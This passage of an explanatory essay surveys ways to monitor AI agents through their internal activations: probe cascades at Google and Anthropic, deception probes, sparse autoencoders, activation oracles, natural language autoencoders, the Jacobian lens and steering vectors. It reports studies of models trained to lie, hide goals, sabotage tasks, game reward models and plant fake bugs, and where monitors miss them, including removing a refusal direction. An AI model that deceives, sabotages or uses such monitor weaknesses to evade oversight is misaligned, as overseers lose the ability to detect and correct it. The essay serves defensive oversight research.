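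When choosing thresholds, the team weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss, because real attacks are rare and most users are doing nothing wrong. The table gives some of the results.

| Classifier | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed | Short attacks missed | Reworded attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 0.5% | 99.1% | 13.7% | 47.6% |
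| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 10.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, highest token per head | 44.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 3.9% |
| Selected probe, highest rolling mean | 1.2% | 3.0% | 8.6% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.6% | 20.7% |

The averaged probe did reasonably well on short attacks but missed nearly every attack in a long prompt. The selected probe applies attention weights within windows of ten tokens and has ten sets of these weights, called heads. Its training included no long prompts. An ordinary attention probe also worked when the team trained it on long prompts, but this cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

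The weakest results are in the last column, for a test that Kramár and colleagues call adaptive. The selected probe missed 42% of the attacks in it. The test was less demanding than its name suggests, because Gemini 2.5 Pro reworded each attack only once, without learning whether the probe had caught it. The team had first built a version that revised its attempts after feedback, but found that it did no better. An attacker who could keep trying against the live system might still do better, and the team doesn't claim that its probes stop such attackers.

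The selected probe scored 2.64% on weighted error, the team's main measure, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.71% for the smaller Flash-Lite. The probe cost over 10,000 times less to run than a language model classifier because it uses activations that the model it monitors has already computed.

Because a probe takes much less computation than a language model, it makes sense to run the probe first and use the language model only for unclear cases. This arrangement, called a cascade, has two thresholds here. It treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if the score is above the upper one, and it sends everything in between to the language model. When about 8% of cases went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error was lower than for the probe or the language model alone. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence for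 the saving in computation is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy. Kramár and colleagues say this work has informed the probes that Google now uses in user-facing versions of Gemini.

### Anthropic's cascade

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system, which monitors both the prompt and the model's response to find exchanges that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system can stop a response partway through.

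Their linear probe joins the activations from all layers into one long list for each token and applies a single set of weights. It performed worse when the team used fewer layers. Such a probe still takes very little compute. On gpt-oss-120b it would have about 104,000 weights, one for each residual-stream number, so scoring a token would take about 200,000 arithmetic operations, compared with roughly 10 billion for the model to process the token.

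The probe averages its logits over the latest 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token doesn't stop a harmless answer. In live use, it instead keeps a running average that gives older tokens less weight, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

Stopping a response midway also creates a problem for training. The labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 0.5, since half of the exchanges that begin this way have a harmful label. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the training loss at each token by

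$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the smoothed logit and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights concentrate. Tokens that already look harmless get almost no weight, so the probe pays little for calling the opening paragraph harmless. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a lot of weight, and rightly so, because one such alarm is enough to cut off the response.

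In the full system, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, a version of the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this job. The final logit is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The system uses about one-fortieth of the computation needed to run an earlier classifier of the same kind on every exchange.

For a month, Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, alongside the live service. It flagged 0.05% of queries. That figure includes any real attacks, so the false positive rate on this traffic can't have been much higher. Two of the team's intermediate systems flagged slightly fewer queries, 0.036% and 0.038%, but needed many times more compute.

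People paid to break the system spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, but no single method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. This is strong evidence, by the field's standards, that the system is hard to break. It doesn't show that the final system is harder to break than the intermediate ones, because one success in 198,000 attempts is hard to distinguish from two in 226,000 against the earlier classifier.

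On past attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, although all were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with the classifier also let fewer attacks through than combining two classifiers. These may be the most useful results for oversight in general, because a probe that tends to fail on different cases from a monitor that reads text is worth adding even where it is the weaker of the two.

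### What carries over to an agent's own misconduct

Both companies built these systems to catch misuse by users, but the engineering applies fairly directly to agents. A probe on the coding agent would need just as little compute per token. The agent's overseer would also have to find a short bad passage in a long run. It could send doubtful steps to a slower monitor.

Detection rates for attack requests don't carry over to deception, mainly because deception is harder to label. A security expert can read a prompt and judge whether it asks for an attack, but whether an agent is deceiving its user depends on what the model takes to be true, which the text may not reveal. Real cases to learn from are also scarce. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out that researchers have no collection of highly capable misaligned models. So they instruct or train models to misbehave,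 and have to hope that real misconduct produces similar internal states.

Mistakes are easier to verify than misconduct because anyone can check whether a tool call was correct. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) reports that linear probes on middle layers could detect kinds of tool-calling error that were absent from their training data. Such a probe would be useful to an overseer, but it wouldn't flag an agent that deletes the correct file for a bad reason.

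### Deception probes

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues introduced one of the most widely tested deception probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They paired factual statements with instructions to be honest or dishonest, and trained a linear probe at one layer to tell the two conditions apart. An answer's score is the average of the probe's scores on its tokens. They reported a detection rate of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

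A larger drop came when the researchers moved from models told to lie to models trained to lie. They trained 13 models with hidden beliefs or habits. One assumes its user is a woman and uses feminine forms when it translates into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. The Goldowsky-Dill design fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on trained ones.

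A new probe from the same team did somewhat better. It reads the model's activations at its yes or no to a follow-up question, "did you lie?" Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, but the team had kept only cases in which the chain of thought revealed the hidden belief, which favours that method.

The Goldowsky-Dill design still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the models trained to lie, meaning it usually scored lies above honest answers, but its threshold was wrong for these models. The team had set the threshold using ordinary chat, as an overseer would probably have to.

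Lie-detection probes may be measuring something other than lies. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on cases where truth was separated from something that usually accompanies it. In one test, the instructions asked for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke this instruction, while a wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes ranked the wrong answers as more truthful, and the exception gave reversed scores on other tests too. The probes seem to have largely learned to detect whether the model was following instructions.

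An honesty probe that actually tracks obedience could be seriously flawed for monitoring agents. If an agent sabotages its user's code because a hidden instruction told it to, the probe might score it as honest.

von Klinski and colleagues got much better results by adding training examples in which the model had instructions to answer wrongly. Their linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.976 at telling true statements from false ones when the model was playing characters such as a conspiracy theorist, with both kinds of statement placed after the same instructions. On that test the Goldowsky-Dill probe with a similar honesty contrast got 0.438. The new probe's perfect scores on the tests for confusions are less impressive, because the team designed its training data to remove those very confusions. They expect that others remain.

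### Warnings before the agent acts

Some probes aim to predict what the model will do. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) used probes on the activations of reasoning text to predict whether an answer would be safe before the model had finished thinking. According to *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), these probes did at least as well as monitors that read the reasoning. A similar probe on the coding agent could raise an alarm while the model is still considering whether to delete the test.

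It is easy to train such a probe on the wrong contrast. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) gives an example involving prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in something the agent reads, such as an email, in the hope that the agent will carry them out. Sinha first trained a probe on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, using the obvious contrast between unsafe runs and all others. The resulting probe mostly detected the presence of an injection. It separated runs with an injection from clean ones perfectly, but among runs with an injection, it was poor at distinguishing those in which the agent obeyed from those in which it didn't, with an AUROC of 0.67 before the action.

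Sinha retrained the probe only on runs with injections, comparing agents that obeyed the injected instruction with agents that ignored it. The AUROC rose to 0.853, up to two steps before the unsafe tool call. The change may help explain why researchers disagree about whether such early warnings are possible. Sinha cites one negative result in which a direction perfectly separated the examples used to build it but didn't fire in any of 342 cases where the model then acted unsafely.

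However, a simple classifier that counted words and word pairs in the text did just as well as the retrained probe, with an AUROC of 0.855. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that the text determines a fixed model's activations, so they can't contain information about the outcome that the text lacks. An ideal monitor with all of the text could therefore always match a probe. In practice, a probe may still be the better choice because it takes little compute, because it needs fewer examples, or because the other monitor doesn't have access to all of the text.

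### Scoring each step of a long task

Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, have the most favourable results so far for probes on agents. Their probes are designed to detect statements that the model takes to be false, and the monitor uses them to check for sabotage indirectly. After each tool call, the software adds a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and fills in the answer "No.", which is a lie if the agent has been sabotaging the task. It scores the activations for that answer, does the same for "Yes.", and takes the difference between the two scores. In a live system, the server could do this on a copy of the cached state to keep the questions out of the agent's own context.

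The team built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts with 28 kinds of material, most of them exchanges from existing datasets with a follow-up question added. The full training set held 152,980 of these, and the probes kept improving as the training data grew to that size. The team trained linear probes and larger ones, including a small transformer that reads across tokens and layers. The extra capacity made little difference on most large models, but on Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, it raised the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.98.

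They then gave agents a main task and, in some runs, a hidden side task against the user's interests. Another language model marked the step where each agent began the side task. Later steps counted as real cases and earlier ones as harmless, even though the hidden instruction was already in the agent's context. This is a good design given Sinha's finding, because a probe that only detected the instruction would raise false alarms on all those earlier steps.

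On SHADE-Arena, a set of 14 scenarios, the best probe on the large model Qwen3.5-397B had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. The difference was larger at a low false positive rate, which is where it matters. At a rate of 1%, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than Kimi K3 did as a monitor.

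This comparison favors the probes more than real use would, for three reasons. The text monitors could read neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt, where the hidden task was written. The agents misbehaved because someone had told them to. And the team set the thresholds for both the probes and the monitors on the test data, so the 1% reflects perfect knowledge of how harmless steps score. The team also had to tune the wording of the question. On BashArena, a second benchmark with long tasks, general questions caused too many false alarms, so the team had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task".

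Another of their experiments closely resembles the case of two agents with identical logs and a harmful instruction trained into one of them. Two models denied having a certain hidden goal, but one was lying because training had given it that goal. With the reasoning removed, the probe scores separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 99.5%.

Results varied for other hidden goals, and the AUROC was only 63% for one model trained to underperform at maths. The probes also had little advantage over the simpler method of measuring the model's own probability of answering yes rather than no to the follow-up question, which gave a median AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the transformer probe.

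The goal in the first experiment was also conditional. The model steered customers towards a particular cloud provider only if its system prompt said they were enterprise customers. When the prompt said the customer was on the free tier, the probe flagged only 2% of the model's denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't "believe" it has the goal then. They may be right, but an overseer who tested the coding agent on date parsers would still get no warning about what it does with login code.

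### From a score to an alarm

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. Gao tested this with Qwen2.5-7B agents that had read a prompt injection. One probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.922 whether an agent would obey the injection. Gao then used separate data to set a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5% of cases. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which an agent obeyed. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, so a probe can rank most cases well and still score a few harmless ones above every case it should catch. Two other monitors in the same experiment had thresholds meant for 10% false alarms, but raised false alarms in 19% and 20% of cases.

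This test was deliberately hard. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, any of which could set off an alarm. There were 38 positive cases, fewer than the 40 that Gao had required in advance. In two easier settings, monitors that combined activations with text detected 64% of high-stakes requests and predicted 72% of refusals, at a threshold meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate.

For agents there is the further problem that a long task gives a probe many chances to be wrong. If each harmless step has a probability $p$ of raising an alarm, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in $n$ steps is

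$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 5%, an honest run has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten steps and a 64% chance over twenty. Even at the 1% per step that Hollinsworth and colleagues used, the chance over 50 steps would be about 39%. Real steps aren't independent, and false alarms probably cluster in certain tasks, so the true figure could be much lower. An overseer can't calculate it from the rate per step and has to measure it on whole tasks.

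Setting a probe's alarm threshold takes more data than it may appear to, because steps from the same task are not independent examples. Gao shows that an overseer needs at least 59 independent harmless tasks just to set a threshold that keeps false alarms to 5% of tasks with 95% confidence. One benchmark of web agents supplied 23, too few even for a 10% limit.

A cascade would make frequent false alarms less disruptive. If the probe's alarm only sends a step to a slower monitor, the coding agent can carry on in most cases. Similarly, Anthropic's probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, but the full system flags only 0.05%. A cascade would not reduce the probe's misses, because a step that the probe scores as harmless never reaches the second monitor. All 38 of the cases that Gao's probe missed would still have gone through.

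## Readouts that are not limited to a chosen signal

A probe detects only a property that someone chose and labeled in advance, and overseers can't list everything that might go wrong. For example, early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish or Arabic to prompts written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, traced this to the model's suspicion, based on slight cues, that the user's first language was not English. Overseers would probably not have thought to build a probe for that suspicion. Several methods aim to reveal such properties without anyone choosing them beforehand, but they take more computation than probes and their output is harder to verify.

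### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder splits each activation into a few parts drawn from a large dictionary. The entries in the dictionary, called features, are directions in activation space, and there are usually many more of them than there are numbers in the activation. For an activation $x$, the autoencoder computes

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat x=W_d f+b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list $f$ gives the strength of each feature, the columns of $W_d$ are the feature directions (each of length 1), and $\hat x$ is the attempt to rebuild the activation from them. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise

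$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features at high strength. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three units of the first direction and four of the second rebuild the activation exactly, with a total strength of 7. Five units of the third direction also rebuild it exactly, with a total strength of 5, so training favors that solution. Researchers hope that directions which rebuild many activations at low total strength correspond to things the model represents.

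Training needs no labels, but someone has to work out afterwards what each feature means, usually by reading the passages where it is strongest. *Towards Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published in its Transformer Circuits Thread in October 2023, used the method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer model. Researchers have since applied the method to much larger models. But the dictionary is fixed after training, and it may have no entry for a concept that was rare in its training data.

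### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by further training a copy of the target model. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this statement true?" After the oracle's second layer, the software adds a target activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

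$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Training then makes the known correct answer more probable, token by token. The training data included questions about a system prompt hidden from the oracle and yes-or-no questions about texts. The oracle also had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the passage that produced the activations. That task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. Training an oracle for a model with 70 billion weights took only 90 GPU-hours.

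Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. In one test, 20 models each gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. But on one of the three kinds of secret, the oracles did worse than a method that didn't use the internals, which was to start a sentence such as "The secret is..." and let the model finish it.

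*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists several problems with these tools. Oracles invent details and give answers too vague to be wrong. They may also reconstruct the nearby text from the activation and answer from that, so the overseer learns nothing that isn't already in the log. The team trained new oracles on questions about what the model would write next, chosen so that the text so far didn't give the answer away. On their benchmark, where 0 is chance, the full set of improvements raised the score from 0.244 to 0.435. They report that the oracles still hallucinate frequently.

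An oracle can accept questions that nobody planned for, but someone still has to ask them, and a question can lead the oracle to make a plausible guess. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their oracles about a model's answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks, the oracle gave a confident but unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

### Natural language autoencoders

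Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method requires no question. It trains two language models together, both made from copies of the target model:

1. The software records an activation $h$ at one chosen layer while the target model reads a text.
2. The first model, the verbalizer, receives $h$ in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description $z$.
3. The second model, the reconstructor, reads only $z$ and tries to produce the original activation.
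4. The reconstructor learns from its error directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions that led to a smaller error more likely.

Both models therefore work to minimise the same quantity:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2,\qquad z\sim\mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid h)$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the team first trained it on summaries by another Claude model, which had instructions to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. After this stage the descriptions accounted for 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and after reinforcement learning for 60–80%.

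The objective does not reward true or readable descriptions, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. The team checked for a code by paraphrasing the final descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

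### Results in audits

The Russian replies are the most convincing case because the researchers later confirmed the explanation. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and the same pattern appeared with four other languages. The team therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

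The team also used descriptions to detect when Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test. This method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced a suspicion. But in a test that tempts the model to blackmail someone, the descriptions revealed suspicion less often than the model's own text did. Most sampled tokens fell outside the short passage where the model wrote that this was a test, and even descriptions of tokens next to that passage didn't mention a test.

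A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on fake research about biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned to exploit these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An auditing agent had to discover both the odd habits and the fact that the model knew they exploited these biases. Agents with a natural language autoencoder sometimes succeeded without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias.

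According to the website Noqta, agents with natural language autoencoders succeeded 12–15% of the time, against under 3% for the baselines. If these figures are right, the method clearly improved on the baselines but still failed in most runs. When agents could search the collection that contained the fake research, searching alone worked well and the autoencoders' descriptions added nothing.

The result also depended on the layer. The successful autoencoder read a layer just before the model's midpoint. Explanations from others, which read a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An overseer wouldn't know in advance which layer to read, and training autoencoders for several layers would take a lot of compute. The reinforcement learning stage for one layer of Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

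### The Jacobian lens and the "global workspace"

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a cheaper readout that produces single words instead of sentences. It measures how a small change to an activation would, on average, affect what the model says at that point or later. For each layer $\ell$, they compute

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

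The Jacobian lens gives every token in the vocabulary a score by multiplying an activation from layer $\ell$ by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual final step. The term $J_\ell$ is a derivative averaged over 1,000 prompts. It describes how the final layer's activation at token $t'$ responds to a change in layer $\ell$ at token $t$. Because of the averaging, a word can rank highly even when the model isn't about to say it.

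Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. These results are good evidence that the models use what the lens shows.

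The "global workspace" in the title comes from a neuroscience theory that most processing in the brain is unconscious, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared store of limited capacity that many other processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the representations their lens finds play a similar role. The model can report them, keep them active on request and use them in many kinds of reasoning. Only about 25 of these representations are typically active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in activations.

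Some of the model's processing does not use these representations. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

The study takes no position on whether models have subjective experience, and *J-Space*, an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, concludes that the results do not show whether Claude has it. The study also does not claim that a language model is built like a brain. In the brain, the theory relies on signals that loop back between regions. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is a commentary on the study by two of the theory's developers. Anthropic invited the commentary, and the team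 revised its report partly in response to their queries, so it is an expert review but not an independent replication.

The workspace claim doesn't cover all reasoning, which is the more important limit for an overseer. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised form of misbehavior might bypass these representations, as the Spanish continuation did. The lens also misses or splits up concepts that have no single-token name.

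In one coding session, Opus 4.6 was asked to find a bug, couldn't, and decided to plant a fake one. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course, then "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. An overseer would want that warning. But a coding agent may also have "fake" in its activations when it writes a fake server for a legitimate test, and we can't tell from one case how often that happens.

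The words in a readout may reflect what a model has learned about, and not only what it is about to do. In one experiment, a model trained to cheat on coding tasks had words such as "fake" and "secretly" in its readouts on ordinary coding requests, while a normal model had almost none. These words already appeared after training on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning had taught the model to cheat.

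### The cost of live use

Suppose the coding agent runs on gpt-oss-120b and produces 100,000 tokens. The estimates below assume about 10 billion arithmetic operations per token and leave out the computation needed to read prompts and attend to long contexts. They also assume that the verbalizer is as large as the agent's model and writes 500 tokens per description, the approximate figure Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give. The sparse autoencoder has 100,000 features, a number I chose for illustration.

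| Readout | Tokens covered | Operations | Compared with running the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all layers | Every token | 20 billion | 0.002% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one layer | Every token | 58 trillion | 6% |
| Jacobian lens, one layer, whole vocabulary | Every token | 120 trillion | 12% |
| Written description | One in 1,000 | 500 trillion | 50% |
| Written description | Every token | 500,000 trillion | 500 times as much |

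A hundred written descriptions would thus take about 25,000 times as much compute as running the probe on every token. They would also cover only one token in every 1,000, so a ten-token passage in which the agent decides to delete a test would have a 1% chance of including a described token. Other tokens might carry traces of the decision, but the blackmail test suggests that an overseer shouldn't rely on this.

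Describing the last token before each risky command would make more sense. At 100 tokens per second, a description would take five seconds, which is an acceptable delay before deleting a file. The overseer could also let a probe choose which tokens to describe, or use the lens to look up only 30 suspicious words, which would take almost no compute. But both shortcuts bring back the original problem of having to decide beforehand what looks suspicious. I think live monitoring will mostly have to use chosen signals, with open-ended descriptions for risky steps, random samples and investigations after an alarm.

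### A fluent description that is wrong

In one of Anthropic's tests, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. If an overseer had received the description "The assistant plans to deceive the user about the tool's result," it would have been clear and consistent with the behavior, but probably wrong.

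The real descriptions did refer to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to an output. The graphs indicated that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and relied on that answer more than on the tool's result. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

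The Jacobian lens could have misled the overseer too. In what appears to be the same test, the lens showed "hiding" before the tool had returned anything. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the system prompt, which told the model that users couldn't see tool outputs.

The overseer can start by checking a description against the log. If the description quotes an instruction that the user never gave, that detail is false, though the general theme may still be right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were more accurate than claims about specific details, and that claims which recurred across neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. The overseer can also sample several answers and check whether they agree. On the secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples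 agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases had such an answer.

Agreement between samples isn't independent confirmation, because the samples come from the same model and can repeat the same mistake. A verbalizer may infer a likely motive from the situation, as a human reader would, even if the activation doesn't contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure accuracy only for claims about the text, which anyone can check. No comparable error rate exists for claims about what a model believes or intends, which are the claims an overseer most needs.

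The descriptions therefore have to be confirmed with other kinds of evidence, such as training data or a change in the model's behavior. In another test, the user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while the system prompt hinted that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the descriptions. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" there, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering vector, and added it to the activations at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, which supports the original description. The behavior was fragile, though, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public API.

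## Changing a model's activations while it runs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned "reward" into "penalty" and steered Opus 4.6 with the result to test an explanation. An overseer could use the same kind of edit to correct an agent during a task. On gpt-oss-120b, the software would add 2,880 numbers to the residual stream at one layer, which takes almost no computation and no retraining. The hard part is finding numbers that change the intended behaviour without changing much else.

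### From contrasting examples to a steering vector

The usual recipe can start from the same examples as the tampering probe: a set $T$ of activations from steps in which the coding agent tampered with a test, and a set $H$ from honest repairs. Instead of training a classifier, the overseer subtracts one average from the other:

$$v=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}x-\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}x$$

This difference of means is the steering vector $v$. While the agent works, the software adds a multiple of $v$ at the same layer, so that each activation $x$ becomes $x+\alpha v$. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards tampering and a negative one pushes it away. The size of $\alpha$ has to suit the model, because too small a value has no effect and too large a value makes the output incoherent.

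Subtracting one average from the other cancels whatever both sets share, such as the programming language, but keeps all the differences between them. If the tampering steps also tended to come late in long sessions, the vector also partly encodes how late a step comes.

*Persona Vectors* (2025) automates the recipe for character traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait, and the vector is again a difference of means. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the trait, which could correct an unwanted habit introduced by further training. Persona vectors can also serve as a readout to detect changes in a model's character after further training, as Lu, Gallagher and colleagues note in *The Assistant Axis* (2026).

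Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, because each feature in its dictionary is a direction. This method doesn't require collecting contrasting examples, but it does require finding a feature that matches the behaviour.

### One edit, two properties

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first measures how strongly the agent leans towards tampering with a test, and the second measures how hurried it is. In the overseer's examples, the agent was more hurried when it tampered, so the tampering steps average (5, 4) and the honest ones (1, 1). The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction $\hat v=(0.8,\,0.6)$. Adding any multiple of $\hat v$ to the activation therefore changes the second number by three quarters as much as the first.

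Besides adding a fixed multiple of $\hat v$, the software can measure how far an activation lies along it and set that reading to a chosen value $c$:

$$x'=x+(c-x\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

Setting $c$ to 0 removes the direction. Arditi and colleagues (2024) did this with a single direction that governs whether a model refuses requests, which also shows how an attacker could disable a safeguard. Capping changes only readings outside a normal range and moves them to the edge of that range. Buurmeijer and colleagues' robot controller also used capping. Clamping a sparse autoencoder feature, as Jørgensen and Hansen do in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), sets the feature's strength to a fixed value and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. A conditional edit changes the activation or leaves it alone depending on a separate signal, called a gate.

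The table shows these edits applied to three steps. The gate in the last row lets the edit through only if the first number is above 3.

| Edit | Tampering step (4, 3) | Hurried, honest step (1, 7) | Ordinary honest step (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add $-2\hat v$ | (2.4, 1.8) | (−0.6, 5.8) | (−0.6, −0.2) |
| Remove the direction | (0, 0) | (−3, 4) | (−0.12, 0.16) |
| Cap the reading at 2 | (1.6, 1.2) | (−1.4, 5.2) | (1, 1) |
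| Remove the direction if the gate opens | (0, 0) | (1, 7) | (1, 1) |

The tampering step and the hurried honest one both have a reading of 5, so adding, removing and capping affect both in the same way. Removal leaves the hurried step at −3 on tampering, far from any value in the examples, and nobody knows how a model would behave there. Capping does leave the ordinary step unchanged. The conditional edit leaves both honest steps unchanged, but only because the example includes a gate that recognises tampering correctly. An overseer who had such a reliable gate might prefer to use it to stop the agent.

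In general, if $\hat w$ is the direction of some other property, also of length 1, a push of size $\alpha$ along $\hat v$ changes that property's reading by

$$\alpha\,(\hat v\cdot\hat w)=\alpha\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. In 2,880 dimensions, two directions chosen at random are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02, so most properties barely move. The ones that do move are those that the model or the examples have tied to the target. In two labelled dimensions, the overseer could avoid the side effect by pushing along (1, 0) instead. A real residual stream has no labels, and the overseer can only protect properties they have thought of and can measure.

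### Steering compared with an instruction

An overseer can also change a model's behaviour by prompting it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with changing activations on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two small open models from Google. The researchers used sets of 500 concepts, with 144 training examples for each. They used each method to bring a concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. For the prompting method, another language model wrote a prompt asking for the concept.

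A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0. A vector that made the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge regardless of the question would therefore score 0. Wu and colleagues used half of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and the other half to test it.

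They also measured how well each method detects a concept in a text. The table gives averages over both models.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Further training with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer at once | 0.938 | 0.543 |
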